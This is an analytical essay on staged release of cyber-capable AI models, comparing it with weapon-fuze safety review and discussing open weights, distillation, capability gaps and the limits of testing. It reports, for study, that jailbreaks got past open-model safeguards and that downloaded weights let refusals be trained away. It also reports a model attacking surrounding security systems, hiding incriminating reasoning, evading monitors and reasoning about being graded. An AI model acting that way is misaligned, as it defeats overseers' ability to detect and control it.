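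One of Anthropic's measures required two people to authorise access to the weights, much like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Another limited how fast data could leave the servers, which relies on the weights file being large. If the file were a terabyte and the limit were 10 million bits a second (both invented figures), copying it out would take more than nine days, which might give monitors time to notice. At the same speed, a thief could take the 266-kibibyte key to a locked model in about a quarter of a second.

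### Weights that developers publish

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, tried a staged release of its open-weight model GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, while selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that trials with universities and security firms found 2,436 verified flaws, over 1,000 of them medium to high risk, in 269 major software projects. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai then released all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them.

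Until the last stage, this resembled a short version of Project Glasswing. Two weeks is enough time to warn the software's maintainers, but hardly enough for them to fix a thousand serious flaws and get the fixes to users.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added safeguards to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The other systems run alongside the model on Z.ai's own service, so a downloaded copy runs without them unless the user chooses to add them.

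*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in this result. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, had already found that safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of two earlier open models.

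### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to teach the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, for less than $600. The cost was low because Meta had already paid for LLaMA's original training.

People disagree about how much of a model's ability distillation can transfer. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance, though they may appear to on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was. His example was the cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.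 That skill is evidence that a Chinese model can be very good, but it is weaker evidence about distillation, because an outsider can't tell how much of it came from another model's answers and how much from Z.ai's own training.

Restricted access probably hinders distillation more than independent development, because a competitor can only learn from the model's answers if it can obtain them. The developer can also watch for distillation attempts, as Anthropic does with Fable's classifiers. This protection weakens if approved users sell their access.

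### Independent development

OpenAI was the first company to come close to Mythos Preview, and it didn't need to copy the model to do so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI counts the advances in hacking ability made by both models among the largest it has seen. Sixteen days is too short to train such a model from scratch, so OpenAI must already have been developing this ability.

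Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, while Mythos 5 had scored 83.8. Z.ai had trained its model specifically for such work by letting it practise in controlled environments. Some people had expected Chinese developers to take much longer. Two months before the result, in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026), the security executive Pukar Hamal argued that China lacked the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. A shortage of chips may still hold back a country's best general model, but it evidently didn't prevent a strong result in one skill a developer chose to focus on.

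Restricting one model also matters less if skilled people can get the same results another way, although they may need more time. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that the best open model now matches and counting the months between the two releases. The result depends on what they test.

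In AISI's July tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the same model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking. Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of general capability. It also has a cybersecurity index, which *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) applied to GLM-5.3.

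| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the gap shrank between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general gap of about three months in October 2025 and slightly more in May 2026. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain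 part of the difference.

The estimates for GLM-5.3 are also hard to reconcile. Counting back six or seven months from its August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. But Fasano and colleagues describe it as about as capable as Mythos Preview, which would make the gap less than five months. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both estimates could be right, since an index averages several tests and a model may match a rival in one skill while trailing it in others.

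On Anthropic's reading, the open model arrived sooner than the 6 to 12 months the company had predicted in April. It arrived later than the most pessimistic forecast, which came from Wendi Whitmore of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. She had warned that similar capabilities would leak or appear in open models within weeks, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense*.

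### A copy with no safe state

A fault in a fail-safe fuze leaves the weapon a dud, but no fault or decision on the developer's side can disable a model that someone has already downloaded. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model, and that it permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

If researchers discover a year after release that a model is much better at designing pathogens than anyone had thought, the developer can switch it off that afternoon if it is hosted. If the model is open, the developer can't recall the copies, and a warning also tells the people who have them what the model can do. The most important tests of an open model therefore have to take place before release, when the fewest people have had a chance to examine it.

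The developer can't see how people use the copies, either. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw this as an argument against banning open models. It does count against the most alarming predictions. But a hosted service keeps records that can link an attack to a model, while the victim of an attack with a downloaded model may never learn which one the attacker used. The absence of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence that an open model hasn't been misused than it would be for a hosted one.

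Anyone who has the weights can also train them further. Trained refusals are often easy to reverse because the model still has the underlying skill. If the developer filtered the skill out of the training data or withheld the module that contained it, the new owner has to rebuild it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood some retraining, but their original training used more than 1,800 times as many tokens. The experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on the training needed to restore the knowledge, and an opponent with more compute might still restore it with much less training than a new model would require.

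### Does scarce hardware help?

Large models need so much memory that few criminals have the equipment to run them at home. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. At one byte per weight, it would fill about 88 top gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.3 would fill ten.

People who don't own the computers needed to run a copied model can rent them. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack would cost about $85 for two closed Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made less progress. Renting gives the owner of the computers a chance to notice misuse, but there are many such owners, and the model's developer has no control over them.

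The hardware barrier also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Scarce hardware can limit how many copies an attacker runs at once and may keep the largest models away from individuals for some months, but it is a poor reason to publish a model whose capabilities would still be dangerous a year later.

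### What open weights are good for

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. AISI notes that an organisation can run the model without sending data to the provider, and adapt it to its own tasks. A hospital, for example, could use such a model on patient records without letting them leave the building. The provider also can't change or retire an organisation's copy. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires.

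Security teams also benefit from open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

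Z.ai also argues that, in fairness, open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools that a few companies would otherwise control. A small testing firm that Anthropic turns away can download GLM-5.3 without asking anyone. Criminals can download it too, but they also misuse closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were planning attacks with mostly closed AI.

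Many of these benefits don't depend on the most dangerous skills. A hospital doesn't need a model that can write exploits to summarise patient records privately, so a developer could leave that skill out and still publish something useful, provided the skill could be separated from the others. Such a model wouldn't help defenders who need exploits to test their own systems.

### What the delay bought

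Glasswing's first partners had nearly five months to fix software before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, while the organisations that joined in June had less than three.

The value of the time gained by a staged release depends on how fast defenders repair the flaws they find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders know of 10,000 flaws and repair 1,000 a month. After five months, 5,000 are still open. If a better model finds 20,000 flaws and the rate of repair stays the same, 15,000 are still open. If defenders instead repair 2,000 of the original 10,000 each month, none are left.

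Software makers did patch flaws at a higher rate in 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 22 September 2026) reported that they had issued patches at record rates since June. In November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

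Horne credited AI in general, not the restricted programmes. The Linux Foundation was one of Glasswing's first partners, so Mythos probably contributed to some of the kernel repairs. But developers could also use GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, and after August they had GLM-5.3. To measure how much restricted access contributed, we would need a record of which model found each repaired flaw. The evidence supports the claim that AI sped up repairs during the delay, but it only suggests that the delay itself was responsible.

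Repairs can also help attackers for a short time, because open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Fewer people had a model of this kind in May than in October, so earlier repairs were worth more. Suppliers now need to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

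On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that attackers were combining software designed for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Resold access is still access to a hosted model, so a provider that identifies the account can close it. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a health care organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

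The timing of the rise fits the release of GLM-5.3, but the NCSC did not attribute the rise to any one model, and Loui was talking about older models. The agency found that the tools gave attackers speed, persistence and low costs but no new capability, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

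This evidence doesn't fully support either side of the argument over access. Restricting Mythos did not protect victims who had left old flaws unrepaired, because attackers could exploit those flaws with older, cheaper models. Repairing newly discovered flaws didn't protect these victims either. But attackers don't yet seem to have made much use of the skill that most worried Anthropic, which was finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws. The delay may have helped, or attackers may not have needed that skill while so many old flaws remained.

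Software also suits this strategy unusually well because a supplier can send one patch to millions of machines overnight. If a model could help somebody make a pathogen, the nearest equivalent to a patch would be a vaccine, better detection or stockpiled protective equipment. These take much longer to produce and distribute, so a lead of four to seven months would provide far less protection.

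## Who decides when access may widen, and on what evidence?

A delay gives defenders time, but somebody has to decide when it ends. Designers of American fuzes share that decision with review boards. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a board, and the boards meet jointly when more than one service uses a munition. Redington writes that every board needs "intimate knowledge" of how the fuze works, with "no secret sauce". A manufacturer therefore can't ask a board to accept any part of the design on trust.

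### Reviewers outside the design team

The Army's board dates from the late 1960s and includes specialists in explosives, electronics, software, human factors and bomb disposal. Janow, who chaired it, describes three safety certificates. The first is optional, the second is required before initial production, and the third before the Army issues the fuze to troops.

Each certificate covers one configuration of the fuze in one use. Janow complains that some contractors and officials had told potential customers that a certified fuze would "automatically" pass in a different weapon. The board reviews new uses and any change that affects the safety system.

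The project team must supply a fault tree and the results of dedicated tests. The tests include drops, vibration, salt fog and extreme temperatures, and some are harsher than anything the fuze should meet in service. The board can make exceptions. It once accepted a type of design that departed from two of its usual principles, partly because the design had been through rough-handling tests with one lock missing.

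If the board refuses a certificate, the official responsible for the programme can still go ahead, but does so against the recorded advice of specialists.

Nuclear weapons programmes also separate safety review from design. Plummer and Greenwood describe a safety group whose funding and management are independent of the designers'. The group lists where a design departs from the safety principles, but doesn't rate the weapon as acceptable. Military and civilian officials receive a final evaluation before the weapon enters the stockpile, and Congress can authorise further reviews. This makes it harder for a design manager to suppress an objection, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on one. When Sandia pressed for changes to older bombs in 1974, officials mostly delayed.

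### How a capability threshold works

AI companies have no equivalent of the fuze standard, so several have written their own rules. In these rules, a capability threshold is an ability that the company considers dangerous, and the company commits to certain precautions once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, has two such thresholds, High and Critical.

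A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached this level. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, much as the fuze standard counts a fuze as armed well before it would work reliably.

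On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company both confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on general sale two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

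Only the version of Astra with full safeguards was open to everyone. Advanced cybersecurity work was at first open to a small group of testers, and members of the Daybreak Blue programme were to follow. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92 percent under Blue's safeguards. Admitting a user to Blue was therefore itself a release decision.

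### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI needed to know what Astra could do and whether the safeguards would hold. To test its abilities, the company's experts had it try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving it ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into a test build of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official version.

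Irregular, the outside company whose exercises had led to Anthropic's incidents, saw large gains but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI made the cautious choice and classified the model as Critical anyway.

Much of the published evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The biology results come from SecureBio, a non-profit research group.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
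|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests written to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its task | 56% of tests | None |
| Refused harmful biology requests | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless biology requests | 99% | 95.3% |
| Solved Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

On this evidence, Astra was better behaved than the previous model but considerably more dangerous if it did misbehave. Better behavior doesn't necessarily offset the greater danger. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does four times as much damage each time, the expected damage doubles. Comparing a new model with the previous one therefore can't establish whether the new one is safe enough. The framework's test for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets no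 numerical threshold.

Astra also did worse than Sol in one respect. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Who made the decision

OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and the leadership decided that Astra could go on sale. OpenAI gave the public only a summary, because some details might help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish the full report, but an outside reviewer could still read it in confidence, as a fuze board reads a design.

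Several outside organisations tested parts of the system, though OpenAI doesn't describe any of them as having a vote. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and found none that met the criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found some that produced help with exploits, and the company acted on them. Its searchers could often see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The outside firms could see which safeguard had blocked a request, which customers don't see. The result fits the fuze boards' view that a reviewer needs to know how the device works, though the two searches also differed in other ways, including computing power.

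OpenAI's non-profit parent also has a Safety and Security Committee with the power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. The committee therefore has a real role. But Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, so he is less independent of the company than the nuclear safety group was of the weapon designers.

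The US government had a smaller part. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies on testing the model. Neither step was a government approval. In June, an export control order suspended Anthropic's two newest models. This shows that the government can stop a model, but the order affected models already in use and was not a regular review before release.

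### Safety cases and reviews between stages

Since Astra's release, OpenAI has moved closer to the practice of other dangerous industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

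The writer of a safety case has to connect each claim to its support. For example, the claim that a model can't attack outsiders during training might rest on the claim that it has no internet connection, which rests on tests of the network. A reviewer can then ask who did the tests and what has changed since. Gaps in the support are harder to see in a list of good test scores.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted. The September guidelines are a first step towards safety cases.

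In November OpenAI described reviewing a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. During research, the company mainly tries to contain the model. It tests whether the model behaves as intended before staff can use it, and adds protection against misuse before public release. The sequence resembles the Army's certificates, but OpenAI is both the reviewer and the organisation that wants to proceed.

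OpenAI has separately proposed a national system of oversight. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that the most detailed part of the proposal was pre-emption, under which federal law would override state law. Measurement methods, threshold definitions and the institutions that would do the assessing were much less developed, although everything else depends on them. Fuze reviewers, by contrast, had written criteria almost from the start, because the Army's fuze board and the first service standards both appeared in the late 1960s.

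### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require much of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

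The embedded evaluators come closest to having a fuze board's "intimate knowledge", because they would have access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei notes that a White House accord advocates similar steps across the industry. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably also send them away, so the legal requirement matters at least as much as the access.

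The waiting period covers the time before release, when a model can already be dangerous inside the company. If the model helps to build its successor, its faults may carry over. But a fixed wait doesn't guarantee safety. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing should mean giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or by requirement, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view and adds that nothing guarantees that OpenAI or Anthropic will allow themselves enough time. A legal minimum would help, provided that reviewers could extend it when the evidence was poor.

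David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means an industry shapes the rules, or the regulator, to suit itself. For example, Anthropic can easily afford an audit that might be too expensive for a new competitor.

Others had raised a similar suspicion in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject, but they wanted regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution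 to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei (2026) had anticipated the charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of capture. That reply addresses motive, which outsiders can't settle. The objection is strongest against rules that cost every company the same. It is weaker against a speed limit on much stronger models, which would bind the leaders first, although a leader might still welcome a rule that stopped its closest rivals from overtaking. Neither version is an argument against independent review itself. Fuze boards depend on people who know the industry well, but the manufacturer doesn't appoint them.

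### Can anyone measure a failure rate?

An independent reviewer would still need evidence to review. For a fuze, engineers can test many identical units in conditions they know from experience, and the American test standard for fuzes dates from 1951. Tests of AI models stop being useful much sooner. OpenAI had already retired the two tests it used to identify High cybersecurity ability, because its models were scoring near the maximum. Astra then scored 100 percent on one of the replacements, possibly because its training data included some of the flaws used in the test. In one task, it failed with the flaw it had been given but succeeded with another that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a further test from flaws published after Astra's training data ended.

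The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional limits for three new tests of dangerous biological skill, and it expects to change those limits. The voltage threshold for fuze initiators probably also began as a compromise. But it was still the same in 1991 as in 1970, although the requirement around it had become stricter.

Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate describes its response to a particular collection of prompts, many more hostile than ordinary traffic, so it doesn't give a failure rate in the engineer's sense either. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would get past the refusals about 59 percent of the time, though it would still have to get past the classifiers. OpenAI has begun to report a more useful figure, the chance that the model withstands all of a given number of attempts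 by an attacker who adapts to its answers. Even that figure depends on how skilled the test attacker is, and a real attacker may be more skilled.

A detonator also behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and OpenAI lists this as a limit on what its tests can show.

Even large samples provide limited assurance. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many serious warnings as Sol. If Astra had received none, that would show, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000 for tasks like those. That would be respectable but still far from one in a million, and it would be weak evidence about a customer with different tasks or bad intentions.

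Developers can support narrower claims by testing one barrier with the others removed, as the Army's board wanted for its exceptional fuze. OpenAI tests the model's refusals without the classifiers. It also trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. But before anyone multiplies the two failure rates, they need to know how often the classifiers miss requests that the refusals have already missed.

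Any figure would also expire quickly. Under the Army's rule, a certificate for GPT-6 Astra would not have covered GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI was selling by December. A safety case could still use the old figure, but it would need an argument that the change hadn't affected the barrier. Early nuclear weapon analysts derived precise probabilities from untested assumptions, and an AI developer under pressure to supply a number could easily do the same.

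### Evidence from each stage of release

The best reply to these difficulties is that staged release produces the missing evidence, because real users bring tasks that the designers of laboratory tests did not anticipate. A persistent model, such as the one for long tasks that OpenAI described in July, has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Limited use of that model by staff revealed failures that the existing tests had missed, and the company used those failures to build new tests. This method suits a hosted model well because the developer can watch it and withdraw it, while an army that discovers a faulty fuze in the field has to recover every one.

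The strength of the evidence from a stage depends on how many sessions it includes. Suppose, for illustration, that the first users complete a million sessions without a serious incident. The rate is then probably below three in a million. If the next stage has 100 million sessions, up to 300 serious incidents would still be consistent with that record. If it has ten million, up to 30 would be. Smaller increases in access therefore make each stage a better guide to the next, but they also keep honest users waiting longer.

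A limited release gives better evidence about accidents than about misuse. If a model deletes the wrong files for one careful company in a thousand, it will probably do so at a similar rate for other companies with similar work. But developers give a restricted model first to the users they trust most, so if a hundred vetted security firms cause no harm, that is very little evidence of what anonymous customers would do.

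A clean record is also evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed a failure. Anthropic's four incidents went unnoticed, at least one of them for months, and during that time its tests appeared to have a perfect record. The developer needs to decide beforehand what would stop the next stage. Otherwise it can explain away each failure as something it has since fixed, especially if it has a commercial launch date to meet.

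Finally, developers learn from graded exposure mainly through failures, so the failures have to be small enough to survive. If an agent oversteps its instructions inside one company, the harm can be limited, and the developer can use the failure to improve its tests. If the restricted skill is designing a pathogen, the first serious misuse might cause an epidemic, so the developer would need convincing evidence from other sources before giving any outside user access.
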